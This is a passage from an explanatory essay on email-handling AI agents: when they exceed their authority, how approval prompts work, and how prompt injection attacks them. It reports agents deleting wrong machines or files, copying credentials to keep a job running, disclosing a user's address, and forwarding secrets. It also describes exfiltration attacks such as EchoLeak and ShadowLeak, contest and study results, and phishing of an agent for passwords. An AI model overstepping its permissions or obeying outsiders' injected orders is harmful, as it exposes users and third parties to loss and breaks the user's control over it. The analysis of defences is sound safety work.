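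The virtual machine example applies to email with little change. An agent told to delete three drafts might, if it couldn't find them, delete three similar ones instead. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model being too eager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively, assuming that "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". This tendency could be stronger when the system prompt told the model to persist.

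*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tests a setup closer to an ordinary mailbox. Its researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw, each with a chat channel and its own email account. The agents had unrestricted access to the machines they ran on and could rewrite the files that held their operating instructions. They answered routine email on their own and referred odd or suspicious messages to their owners. Over two weeks, twenty researchers approached them with attacks and ordinary requests, and the team wrote up eleven cases.

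In one case, someone who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its local email setup, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so with the number included. It had apparently applied a rule about Social Security numbers only when the request mentioned one.

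The eleven cases were selected from two weeks of probing, so they don't show how often agents fail, and few consumer products give an agent this much freedom. But neither of these requests required any technical skill beyond writing an email.

### The argument from incomplete instructions

An explanation other than immature software comes from the economics of contracts, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No contract provides for every situation, but contracts between people still work because law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms. An instruction to an agent is also incomplete. If the agent can't reliably supply the missing terms, it will sometimes do things its user never wanted, however well it understands the words.

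The incidents fit this account unevenly.

| Incident | What the user had said or allowed | Would a fuller instruction have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Robb's address and pickup | Always allow messages to buyers | Yes |
| Offer $100 below the minimum | A minimum price | No, he had set the limit |
| Bank balances | Nothing about banking | No, the user had asked for nothing |
| Reminder about a Signal message | Possibly access to notifications | Yes, or a narrower permission |
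| Yue's inbox | Do nothing without approval | No, the agent lost the instruction |
| Wrong virtual machines | Delete three named machines | Probably ("and no others") |
| Copied credentials | Keep the job running | Yes |

An eighth incident fits worst of all, because the agent wasn't filling a gap in anyone's instructions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files "in a handful" of cases when it ran with full access to their computers. It tried to change a setting for a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the user's home folder. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". The model would have made the same mistake even if the user had explicitly forbidden deletion.

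Incomplete instructions explain perhaps half of these cases, but they can't explain them all. The proportion means little, since journalists and OpenAI chose the examples.

No request lists every exception, so a user can avoid much of the trouble by listing what is allowed instead. If the agent may do only what she has named, forgetting an item is inconvenient but does no harm. Sol's errors came from the opposite default, which allows whatever the user hasn't ruled out. But people tend to name permitted acts in general terms. Robb's list had one entry, messages to buyers, and it was too broad. Axios reports that users can limit a Muse permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period. A permission for one evening's messages about one keyboard would still have covered the address. To exclude it, the permission would have had to distinguish messages by what they commit the user to,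 which requires some judgement about content.

People fill the gaps in their instructions with shared norms. A friend selling Robb's keyboard would not have told the buyer that Robb was in without knowing it. The friend might well have given out the address, since a pickup needs one and Robb had put it in the template. A sensible friend might also have accepted a low offer for a CA$15 keyboard without ringing him first. Human assistants misjudge such things too, but they can ask in passing, and they know they will have to face the person afterwards.

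Norms about software are even less settled. Meta considers that someone who grants access to notifications has also granted access to their contents, which astonished some of its own employees. If they don't share the company's understanding of a permission, it is hard to say which norm the agent should have followed.

**Agents fill the gaps unreliably.** OpenAI's comparison supports this for coding, and *Agents of Chaos* supports it for agents with wide access and few restraints. Robb's case is weaker support than it seems, because the template and the permission account for much of what happened. Nobody has published how often agents overstep when handling ordinary email, or how often human assistants overstep when given the same instructions. Without the second figure, it is unclear whether agents are less reliable than human assistants.

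A narrower version of the argument holds. An agent would sometimes exceed its authority even if it never lost an instruction or invented a fact, because users don't always say what they want and the agent has to guess. How often this happens depends heavily on what developers choose to have the agent do when it is unsure.

### Whether better models would close the gap

Agents may exceed their authority less often as models get better at guessing what users would allow. OpenAI says that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests, including unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. That suggests progress, although OpenAI is assessing its own product.

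The previous upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, had made overstepping more common. Sol was the more capable model, and OpenAI suspects it overstepped more often partly because it was more persistent. A model that gives up at the first obstacle won't look for credentials. Greater ability helps an agent both work out what its user would want and get round obstacles, so its effect on overstepping depends on what the developer trains for. Developers also have reasons to train against too much caution. One of the environments in the GPT-5.6 card tests whether agents ask permission when the task is already clear, which is counted as avoiding work.

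If an agent makes 20 decisions a day about what its user would accept and gets 99.9% of them right, it still makes about seven wrong ones a year. At 99.99% it makes fewer than one, which many people would gladly accept from a human assistant. That improvement would considerably strengthen the case for delegation, but the user still couldn't predict from the error rate whether the remaining mistake would be accepting a slightly low price or disclosing her address.

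Learning the user's preferences should help with decisions that recur. After Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, Muse promised to follow the rule. If it stores the rule somewhere safer than where Yue's instruction was kept, he shouldn't have the same problem again. Learning works worst for rare, harmful acts, which matter most, because the agent has few examples to learn from and the user may correct it only after the harm is done.

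Preferences also depend on circumstances. The caterer gives her home address to clients who come for tastings, but she might not give it to one who has sent her three angry emails about a deposit. Her past behaviour wouldn't show this if no client had been angry before. A capable model could infer it from the tone of the emails, but only if it had read them. This is a drawback of the whole approach, because an agent that knows its user well enough to guess her wishes also has more to disclose when it guesses wrong. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compared using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list, and told the Associated Press that both the help and the risk depend on which keys you hand over.

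Sometimes the user has no preference for the agent to learn. Suppose a client asks the caterer's agent whether she would do a wedding abroad, for twice her usual fee, in the week of her son's exams. She has never thought about it, so even a perfect record of everything she has written would not contain the answer. An agent that accepts on her behalf has made the decision for her, even if she is later pleased with it.

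## Asking the user for approval before acting

When a client offers the caterer twice her usual fee for a wedding abroad, her agent can ask whether she wants the job instead of guessing. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the decision stays hers. But an agent that asks about everything leaves her much of the work, and a user who gets fifty questions a day may stop reading them. Approval protects her only if the agent asks about the right actions and she pays attention when it does.

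### Which acts need consent

Agents are strictest about asking for approval before purchases. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things. The user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after this approval, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). A dot therefore can't pay through Wallet without the user's approval.

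A dot can also pay without Wallet by using cards the user has already saved on shops' websites, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. Those purchases still need approval, but without Wallet's biometric check, the safeguard presumably depends more on the dot asking first.

Duet also needs approval for purchases, which it makes through Link or Shopify's Shop Pay. The Indian Express reports that Duet shows users exactly what it plans to do before it sends a message. People can also connect Claude to their inbox without Duet. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, warns them against letting Claude send email without their approval, which assumes that they can choose whether to require it.

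Users can give some approvals in advance. Robb did so when he chose "Allow Always" in Muse, and Google's agent has a similar setting for routine acts. A user can also write her own rules. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot to get her approval of the exact wording and recipients of each message before sending it. It also suggests a rule that a budget only limits spending, so setting aside $100 for a coffee maker doesn't give the dot permission to buy one. But these rules are only text in the model's context, so an agent can lose them, as Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait.

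Pratidin Time reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits, product categories and time windows in advance instead of approving every purchase. The $100 budget would then count as permission to spend.

Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts, even with the user's approval. This protects users who approve without reading and those whom a scammer has talked into a transfer, but it also blocks users who know what they want. The strength of such a ban depends on how the developer enforces it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that browsed and acted online, to refuse account transfers and similar tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it refused 89% of them, fewer than either version of its predecessor, Operator (92% and 98%). Withholding the tool for transfers would enforce the ban more firmly than training the agent to refuse.

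### When a second model does the checking

Many of Duet's actions are neither forbidden nor important enough to show the user. Anthropic checks these with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The company uses the same classifier in Claude Code, its programming agent. Another classifier in Duet is meant to stop it from sharing credit card and government ID numbers. Duet may share details of the user's health or finances only if the user has explicitly told it to.

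A reviewing model can check the thousandth action as carefully as the first. But it may miss the same errors as the model it checks, especially if the two are similar, and it has only the information the developer gives it. If the caterer decided last week to stop offering discounts and told nobody, a reviewer that sees her old emails will approve a discount. It can check whether an action fits what she has said, but its approval doesn't mean she has consented.

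Help Net Security reports that Duet asks for the user's approval only before sending "potentially sensitive" messages. If so, the classifier may be the only check on a routine reply.

### Whether agents ask when they should

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files (OpenAI, 2025). The model should identify which actions depend on an assumption about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a later revision also has the model check with the user when it expects she might not endorse her own request on reflection. The same revision lets users explicitly override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects. Thezvi regrets this, though he notes an argument that it changes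 little in practice.

OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask. Its test of "confirmation recall" uses actions that call for a question, such as completing a purchase or sending an email:

confirmation recall = actions the agent correctly confirmed first ÷ actions it should have confirmed

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test, but it gives no corrected figure. The agent did better on critical actions, scoring 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. A score of 99.9% implies at least several hundred trials, but OpenAI doesn't say how many trials the perfect scores are based on. If there were 100, the agent could still fail to ask up to about 3% of the time.

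Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI's *o3 cua system card*, published for the second version of Operator, reports a confirmation rate of 94% for that version and 92% for the first. The later ChatGPT agent system card reports 92.1% and 90.8% for the same two versions. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, which is about as large as the gap between the versions.

Recall also doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be useless. A test would need to count those questions and check what the agent tells the user. If a caterer's agent asks "Shall I confirm Friday with the client?" and its email also promises a discount, the caterer's yes doesn't cover the discount.

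These results are for 2025 products and don't carry over to dots, which run on newer models. OpenAI says that since September dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. That would be an improvement if it holds up, but it also requires a dot to decide whether an earlier approval covers the new case. Newer models don't always ask more reliably, as Sol's choice of the wrong virtual machines showed.

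When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as an email account, it went into "Watch Mode" and paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This older safeguard is hard to combine with always-on agents such as dots and Duet, which people use largely so that they can be elsewhere.

### Whether users read what they approve

Superhuman's figures are among the few on what people do with an agent's drafts. The estimate that users sent 24% of all drafts unedited within a day depends on AI Central's reading of them. Superhuman's co-founder, Vohra, writes in *Introducing: Auto Drafts 2.0* that "40% of Auto Drafts are sent within 1 day, and 60% are sent unedited". AI Central takes the 60% as a share of the drafts sent within a day, but it could also mean 60% of all drafts. In that case, at least a third of the unedited drafts were sent after the first day.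 That seems slow for email replies, so AI Central's reading is more plausible.

We can't tell from either reading how carefully users check the drafts. If 60% of the drafts that users send are right as written and they correct all the others, 60% go out unedited and every email sent is correct. If only 40% are right and users miss the problem in a third of the rest, another 20% go out unedited. The total is again 60%, but one in five of the emails sent is wrong.

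Superhuman aims to eliminate the need for editing. In *New in Superhuman Mail*, Vohra promised users of an earlier version that soon "you wouldn't need to edit at all". This is sensible for a draft that says "Thanks, got it", but the errors that matter are often harder to notice. In one journalist's trial, Superhuman's agent drafted an acceptance of a meeting after midnight, which most people would notice. It also drafted emails confirming embargo terms, which set the time before which a reporter may not publish, and a wrong date in one of those would look normal.

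Observer's *How Rahul Vohra's Superhuman Becomes Grammarly's Bet on A.I. Email* (2026) gives two more of the company's figures. Users who adopt its AI features handle 34% more email and save more than four hours a week. For someone who used to spend 15 hours a week on email, that would mean about 45% less time per message. Much of the saved time could be typing, which is no loss. But some of it may be time people used to spend thinking about what they were agreeing to, and the company's figures can't separate the two.

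Psychologists call this risk automation bias. People tend to accept what a usually reliable machine proposes and to overlook problems it doesn't point out. Researchers have studied it mainly in settings such as cockpits, where the operators are trained and know that lives depend on them. The caterer approving emails between deliveries has less reason to be vigilant. Her agent's reliability adds to the problem, because nearly all the drafts she checks are fine.

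A company could measure how carefully users check drafts by planting a few mistakes and counting how many of them users catch, as long as it blocked any draft with a missed mistake from being sent. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners examine. The company could also record the time between opening a draft and sending it, since a user who approves a 200-word email after one second hasn't read it.

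### Ninety-one errors a year

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day and gets 1 in 200 wrong. It would take 18,250 actions a year and make about 91 errors, or one every four days. If the user reviews every action, about 9 of those errors get through if she catches 90% of them, and about 64 if she catches 30%.

At 30%, she still approves 50 actions a day. At ten seconds each, that takes about 50 hours a year and prevents 27 errors, or nearly two hours for each error prevented. She would probably also overestimate the protection, because she remembers the errors she caught.

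How often the agent asks for approval matters less here than how attentive the user is. If the agent asks about only 91% of its actions, and its failures to ask are unrelated to its mistakes, 66 errors get through with an inattentive user, compared with 64 if it always asked. With an attentive user, 16 or 17 get through instead of 9. In practice, the agent is probably more likely to skip asking when it is making a mistake, because an agent that has misunderstood its job is also less likely to see a reason to ask.

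To show her fewer actions, the agent could ask only about the riskiest tenth, or five a day. Alternatively, a reviewing model could check every action and pass the suspicious ones to her. If the reviewer flagged 80% of the errors and mistakenly flagged 1% of the correct actions, she would get about 255 questions a year, or five a week, and nearly three in ten would concern a real error.

| Arrangement | Questions a year | Errors that get through |
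|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 91 |
| User reviews everything and catches 90% | 18,250 | 9 |
| User reviews everything and catches 30% | 18,250 | 64 |
| User reviews the riskiest tenth, which contains half the errors, and catches 90% | 1,825 | 50 |
| Reviewing model flags cases, and the user catches 90% of the errors among them | 255 | 26 |

The rates are invented, and the last two rows assume that a user who gets fewer questions reads them properly. If she does, asking about only the riskiest tenth of actions catches more errors than having her review everything, which catches 30%, whenever that tenth contains more than a third of the errors. Asking about a random tenth would catch only 9% of the errors, so the benefit depends entirely on how well the agent can identify its doubtful actions.

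### Fewer questions or more

The table supports the argument for fewer prompts. Each trivial question uses up attention the user will need for a serious one, and frequent questions can drive her to turn them off altogether. Someone who has approved thirty identical replies to buyers will be strongly tempted to choose "Allow Always". If she does, the agent will also stop asking about her address.

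The case for more prompts starts from the fact that some errors do far more harm than others. Sixty-four misfiled newsletters are a nuisance, but one email that accepts a ruinous contract could close the business. OpenAI's *operator system card* gives mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" as one reason for Operator's confirmation prompts. Even if a user catches only 30% of such errors, that is worth ten seconds of their time.

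There is also reason to distrust agent developers who argue that fewer questions make users safer. They want their product to feel effortless, and every question makes it feel less so. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* predicts that companies will be tempted to make controls over personal data less of an obstacle, because their services become more useful with more data. When a company removes a prompt, users notice the convenience at once and the errors perhaps months later. Developers who make this argument should be able to show that users catch more of the serious errors when they are asked fewer questions.

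The two sides mostly have different acts in mind. An agent doesn't need approval to archive a newsletter, and hardly anyone wants it to sign a lease without asking. The dispute is about the acts in between, and for those it helps to write down the burden of asking the user and the harm that asking would prevent.

### A rule for when to ask

Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the user would notice if asked, h the harm that would remain after everyone had undone what they could, and a the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

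p · d · h > a

Suppose a question takes the caterer 20 seconds and her time is worth $30 an hour, so a is about 17 cents. If p is 1 in 200 and d is 90%, the agent should ask when a mistake would cost more than about $37. An unwanted 10% discount on a $3,000 wedding costs $300, so the agent should ask. A tasting booked for the wrong hour costs perhaps $20 of trouble, because a second email usually fixes it, so the agent can go ahead. For the wedding abroad, the agent has no idea what she wants. If p is one half, it should ask when a mistake would cost more than about 37 cents.

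If she catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to about $111. That makes sense for small matters, since there is little point in asking someone who isn't reading, but her inattention is a poor reason not to ask about a $3,000 payment. The agent should instead ask in a way that is harder to approve without reading, for example by making her type the amount, or the developer should set a limit that her approval can't override. The cost a also includes more than her 20 seconds, because each extra question makes her a little less attentive to the others.

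Reversibility affects h, but an act can be reversed only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The caterer can easily restore an archived message, but only if she learns that it is missing. An agent that acts without asking should therefore list what it did somewhere she will see. OpenAI lets users look through a dot's current tasks and recent results. Developers can also make more acts reversible. If an agent holds each routine email for half an hour before sending it, she can cancel a bad one without having to approve the rest.

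The harm h has to include harm to other people. In Robb's keyboard sale, the buyer also made a wasted trip. An agent that counted only the user's losses would be too willing to harm strangers, and asking the user wouldn't fix this if she doesn't care about them. Sometimes the user's approval isn't enough. If a new client asks a caterer for a reference, the caterer can't consent to giving out another customer's phone number, because the privacy at stake is the customer's. Even if the caterer approves, the agent should write to the customer first to ask.

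An agent can act without asking, and record what it did, when a mistake would do little harm, be easy to undo and affect only its user. It should ask before it spends money, makes a promise, discloses something private or does anything the user couldn't undo, unless the user has already approved that specific kind of act within a set limit. If an act needs someone else's consent, the agent should get it from that person.

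### When the answer is late, bundled or out of date

At ten, a client emails a caterer to ask whether she can move her noon tasting to one. The caterer is driving and doesn't answer when her agent asks for approval. Waiting would in effect refuse the request, but agreeing might commit the caterer to two clients at once. The agent could tell the client that the caterer hasn't confirmed yet and that the tasting stays at noon unless the client hears otherwise. That message promises nothing new, so the caterer could reasonably approve it in advance for all such cases.

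An agent may also let the user approve twelve drafts with a single button. This saves eleven taps, but it makes it easy to approve a contract along with eleven thank-you notes. Bundling works if the drafts are similar and low-risk, so the agent should ask about the contract separately.

Approval can also go out of date. Vohra writes that Superhuman's drafts update as facts change, which helps when a proposed time is no longer free. But if the caterer reads a draft at nine and presses send at noon, the text may have changed in between. Her approval covers what she read, so software that changes a draft after she opens it should mark the change and ask her again if it affects a price, a date or a promise.

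## Incoming messages that give the agent orders

The caterer can approve or refuse what her agent proposes, but any email it reads may also contain a request, and its job includes acting on some of those requests. A client might write, for example, "please move the tasting to Friday." Prompt injection exploits this by getting the agent to carry out an outsider's order with the caterer's permissions.

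### Why a model can take an email for an order

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types database code into a form, for example in the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending code and data separately, so that a surname can never run as code. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the caterer's request and the client's email as one stream of text.

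Developers label the parts of the stream and train models to give some labels more weight than others. OpenAI calls its version of this training the Instruction Hierarchy (*Understanding prompt injections*, 2025). But a model learns this ranking from examples, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the ranking in cases the examples didn't cover.

Forbidding the agent to act on any emailed request wouldn't work either, because it could then no longer move the tasting. It has to act on some outsiders' requests and not others, and often it can't tell which from the wording. For example, the client who owes the money might properly write "Please send me the invoice", but a thief could send the same message.

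### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs only an email address to send instructions to an agent, but if he plants them on a web page, he has to wait for an agent to visit it. In the attacks that Wu and colleagues studied, the attacker has no access to the user's device, password or mail server, and he can't see the system prompt.

Fowler (2026) points out in *Agentic Email* that many services reset forgotten passwords by email. An attacker who gets an agent to pass on a reset message can take over the user's account on that service.

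The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent can reach private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. An email agent with permission to send meets all three. Its user can't easily remove the private data or the untrusted content, because both are in the mailbox, but she can remove the agent's ability to send data out. Fowler describes someone whose agent has read-only access to email and no internet connection. It leaves its drafts in a plain text file, where formatting can't hide anything from the person who reviews them. Fowler notes that such an agent is far less capable.

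If an agent can open web addresses, an attacker can steal private text without having the agent send an email. The attacker gets the agent to add the text to a web address on his own server and open that address, which records the text in the server's log. Researchers used this method in two attacks on widely used products in 2025.

Aim Security found a flaw known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. An outsider's email could make Copilot collect other data it had access to and put it into an outgoing request, without the user clicking anything. Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, when Willison (2025) wrote about it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent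 Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The ShadowLeak attack worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with instructions, invisible to a human reader, for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address with that information added to it. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so it left no trace on the user's computer or employer's network. The security company Radware (2025) reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June and heard on 3 September that OpenAI had fixed it.

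Willison's conditions apply to data theft. An agent that can't send anything out may still follow an email's instructions to delete mail or give its user a false summary.

### A contest with 839 attackers

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show that attacks can work, but not how often. Microsoft researchers and others ran a contest to find out. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. The assistant ran on one of two fairly small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its simulated user asked for something innocent, such as a summary of recent mail.

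To succeed, an email had to be among the messages the assistant retrieved, get past the defences, and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest version, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. The contestants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they knew how the defences worked and learned which stages each attempt had passed.

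In the first round, about 3,000 of the 371,000 emails (0.8%) passed every stage. Another 21,400 would have passed if a detector hadn't caught them, so the detectors stopped about seven in eight of the attacks that otherwise worked. Disguising an attack also seems to have made the assistant less likely to act on it, since the assistant called its sending tool for 19% of the emails that a detector caught but only 4% of those that escaped.

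The low success rate per email is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. In the hardest version with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that attacked a text classifier eventually beat it, and one team in six beat all the defences combined. After the organisers strengthened the defences for the second round, no email got past the full set with GPT-4o-mini. They changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped.

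Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on newer models and counted how often each made the forbidden tool call. GPT-4o made it in 58% of the attacks, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning in about 23%. On earlier tests of agents, which mostly reuse a few fixed templates, GPT-5 failed at most 0.2% of the time.

### Sixty-three applications

Wu and colleagues attacked software that people can install. They first ran 480 controlled trials on six models, trying to steal private mail, send phishing emails from the user's account, give the user false information and tamper with the mailbox. Their emails misled the agent about the state of the mailbox, so that the harmful act looked like part of the user's own task.

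The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%). Four older methods, which openly contradict the user's instructions with an outsider's order, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13%. The most successful alternative, which refines an attack by trial and error before sending it, reached 33.13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack best, failing in 57.5% of its trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in 85%. A request for the user's confirmation or further authorisation stopped the attack in only 12 trials.

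The team then tried to steal invented private data from 63 email applications, using its own accounts. It succeeded against all 63 with each of the six models, after an average of 1.84 attempts. The team could retry after a failure, so this result isn't comparable with the 73.54%, which counts single attempts. Of the 67 vendors it told, 22 acknowledged the risk. The disclosures led to 16 identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out. The applications came from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code, so the result doesn't show how Muse, dots or Duet would have done.

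Both studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. Abdelnabi and colleagues had another model write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest, and 10 of them (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. The attack by Wu and colleagues worked in 58 of 80 trials (72.5%). The set-ups differed, and nobody had refined the 500 attacks against GPT-5.2. Even so, a low success rate for familiar attacks is poor evidence of how a model will handle an unfamiliar one.

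### When the email simply asks

Some attacks need no disguise. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis describes four tests of Pinchy, an agent it built on OpenClaw and connected to a Gmail inbox full of invented business data. Varonis tested the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, under two sets of instructions. One set covered ordinary office work and the other also warned about phishing, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*.

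In one test, a sender claiming to be "Dan", the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail address, said there was an emergency and asked for access to a company system. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent him passwords and access keys. In another, a sender claiming to be a colleague working from home asked for the week's customer list, and Pinchy sent the details of 247 corporate customers. It failed both tests under both sets of instructions, although the stricter set required it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

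Pinchy was much better at spotting technical tricks. It traced a fake timesheet application to a suspicious website and refused to give the application access. It refused a gift-card scam at once under the stricter instructions, but under the ordinary ones it opened the link and filled in the form with made-up details before it recognised the fraud.

Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and separates it from prompt injection, because the emails contained nothing that a filter for hidden instructions would catch. They still fit the broader definition used here, because the agent carried out outsiders' requests as if they were orders. The distinction matters more for choosing a defence, since looking for suspicious text won't stop Dan. Establishing who he is might, though sender authentication has its own difficulties. Varonis sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in these findings,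 and its four staged tests don't give a failure rate. They do show that a written instruction to verify identities can fail against an ordinary office email.

### Known harm

Researchers carried out all of these successful attacks. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats ShadowLeak as a demonstration with no known victims. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". In February 2026 Fowler had not heard of any major breach through email agents, though he warned that this could give a false sense of security.

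This is evidence that such attacks were uncommon, but it has two weaknesses. ShadowLeak left nothing for a victim to find, so it could have had victims without anyone knowing. The statements also date from before Muse, dots and Duet, when far fewer people had given an agent permission to send their email, so criminals had less reason to write attacks for these agents.

### A small rate and many messages

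Suppose each hostile message has a probability p of succeeding, and the results are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile message independently has a 0.1% chance of manipulating the agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 such messages will succeed.

| Success per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
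|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If 2% of hostile emails succeed, the rate measured for GPT-5.2, an agent that receives one a week would have a 65% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of no more than about one email in 5,200.

The outcomes of real messages aren't independent. If an attacker sends the caterer 1,000 copies of one email and her agent resists the first, it will probably resist most of the others, and her risk is far below 63%. This dependence can also help the attacker, because an email that works on one agent will probably work on many others that run on the same model, and he can send it to all their users for almost nothing. Even at a 0.1% success rate, one email to each of a million users would be expected to succeed about 1,000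 times.

### Training and filters

Wu and colleagues tested their attack against several kinds of defence, again with 480 trials for each.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.5% |
| General warnings and markings | Tell the model to distrust outside text, or set that text apart | 71–73% |
| Detectors | A language model looks for suspicious emails | 70–71% |
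| AlignmentCheck | A model compares the agent's steps with the user's task | 37.5% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tool calls a task may include | 26.7% |
| EmailStateGuard | Software checks the email's claims and the proposed act | 0% |

The table leaves out training a model to resist injected orders, because the team couldn't retrain commercial models. Training is the most convenient defence, since the user doesn't have to do anything and the agent can still take on any task, but it gives no guarantee. Meta trained a model called SecAlign specifically against prompt injection. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on older tests, but attacks from the contest succeeded 32% of the time. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that training alone will ever be enough. They point to image recognition, where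 researchers have worked for over a decade on pictures altered to fool a model and still have no general solution.

Newer models seem to resist the known attacks better. OpenAI says that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but the company doesn't say how many fail.

A filter inspects each email before the agent acts on it. In the contest, the text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the first-round attacks that had triggered the sending tool, while a language model asked to judge each email caught 99.4%. Combining the detectors raised this to 99.8%. In the table, by contrast, 70–71% of attacks got past detectors, because the attack didn't look like an order to the agent and the detectors had no way to detect that its claims were false. Ordinary spam and phishing classifiers also did badly, flagging between 5% and 9% of the same emails.

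Filters also flag some honest mail. The contest's organisers kept false alarms below 5%. For someone who receives 120 messages a day, a 5% rate would mean up to six wrongly flagged every day, and the caterer might lose a new client as a result. A stricter filter would flag more of the requests that clients routinely make. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest that a detector should consider whether an instruction addresses the user or her assistant, which acts the current task calls for, and whether the user asked for the act that the agent proposes. This test would allow a client's "please move the tasting" but not a client's request for the caterer's passwords.

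### Checking the claim instead of the wording

Wu and colleagues built EmailStateGuard, which checks an email's claims about the mailbox with the mail provider instead of judging whether the email looks suspicious. If a claim is true, the software also checks that the proposed action, its recipient and its scope suit both the user's task and the problem the email reports. For example, a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to a stranger.

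None of the 480 attacks got past these checks, which is a strong result. But it is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. The team also designed the defence to stop its own attack, and no attacker had a chance to adapt to the defence.

The method works only for claims that can be checked against a trustworthy record. A mail provider's records can show whether a mailbox is full, but not whether Dan is really locked out of the company's system or whether the caterer promised a client a discount over the phone. Developers could extend the method to other records, such as a shop's order history or a staff directory, but they would have to build a separate check for each kind of claim.

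### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an agent built on current models can't reliably guarantee safety if it must be able to do any task. They propose restricting the agent so that once it has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger a consequential action, even if it completely fools the model.

In their example, an assistant can read and write its user's email and calendar, and she asks it to send the day's schedule to her boss. An ordinary agent reads the calendar before deciding what to do, so a stranger can try to influence that decision by putting an invitation in the calendar.

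The simplest remedy is to have the agent make its plan before it reads anything. Here the plan is to read today's calendar and then email the result to the boss. The software carries out only these two steps, so the invitation can't make the agent write to the stranger or search the mailbox for passwords. The invitation can still change what the boss receives, for example by adding a meeting that doesn't exist.

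Developers can further separate reading from acting by using two models. One plans and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. If the task needs an address from someone's email, the reading model finds it and ordinary software stores it under a placeholder. The planning model can then have a message sent to the placeholder without seeing the address itself. This keeps the email's text from giving the planning model new orders, though a dishonest email could still supply the wrong address.

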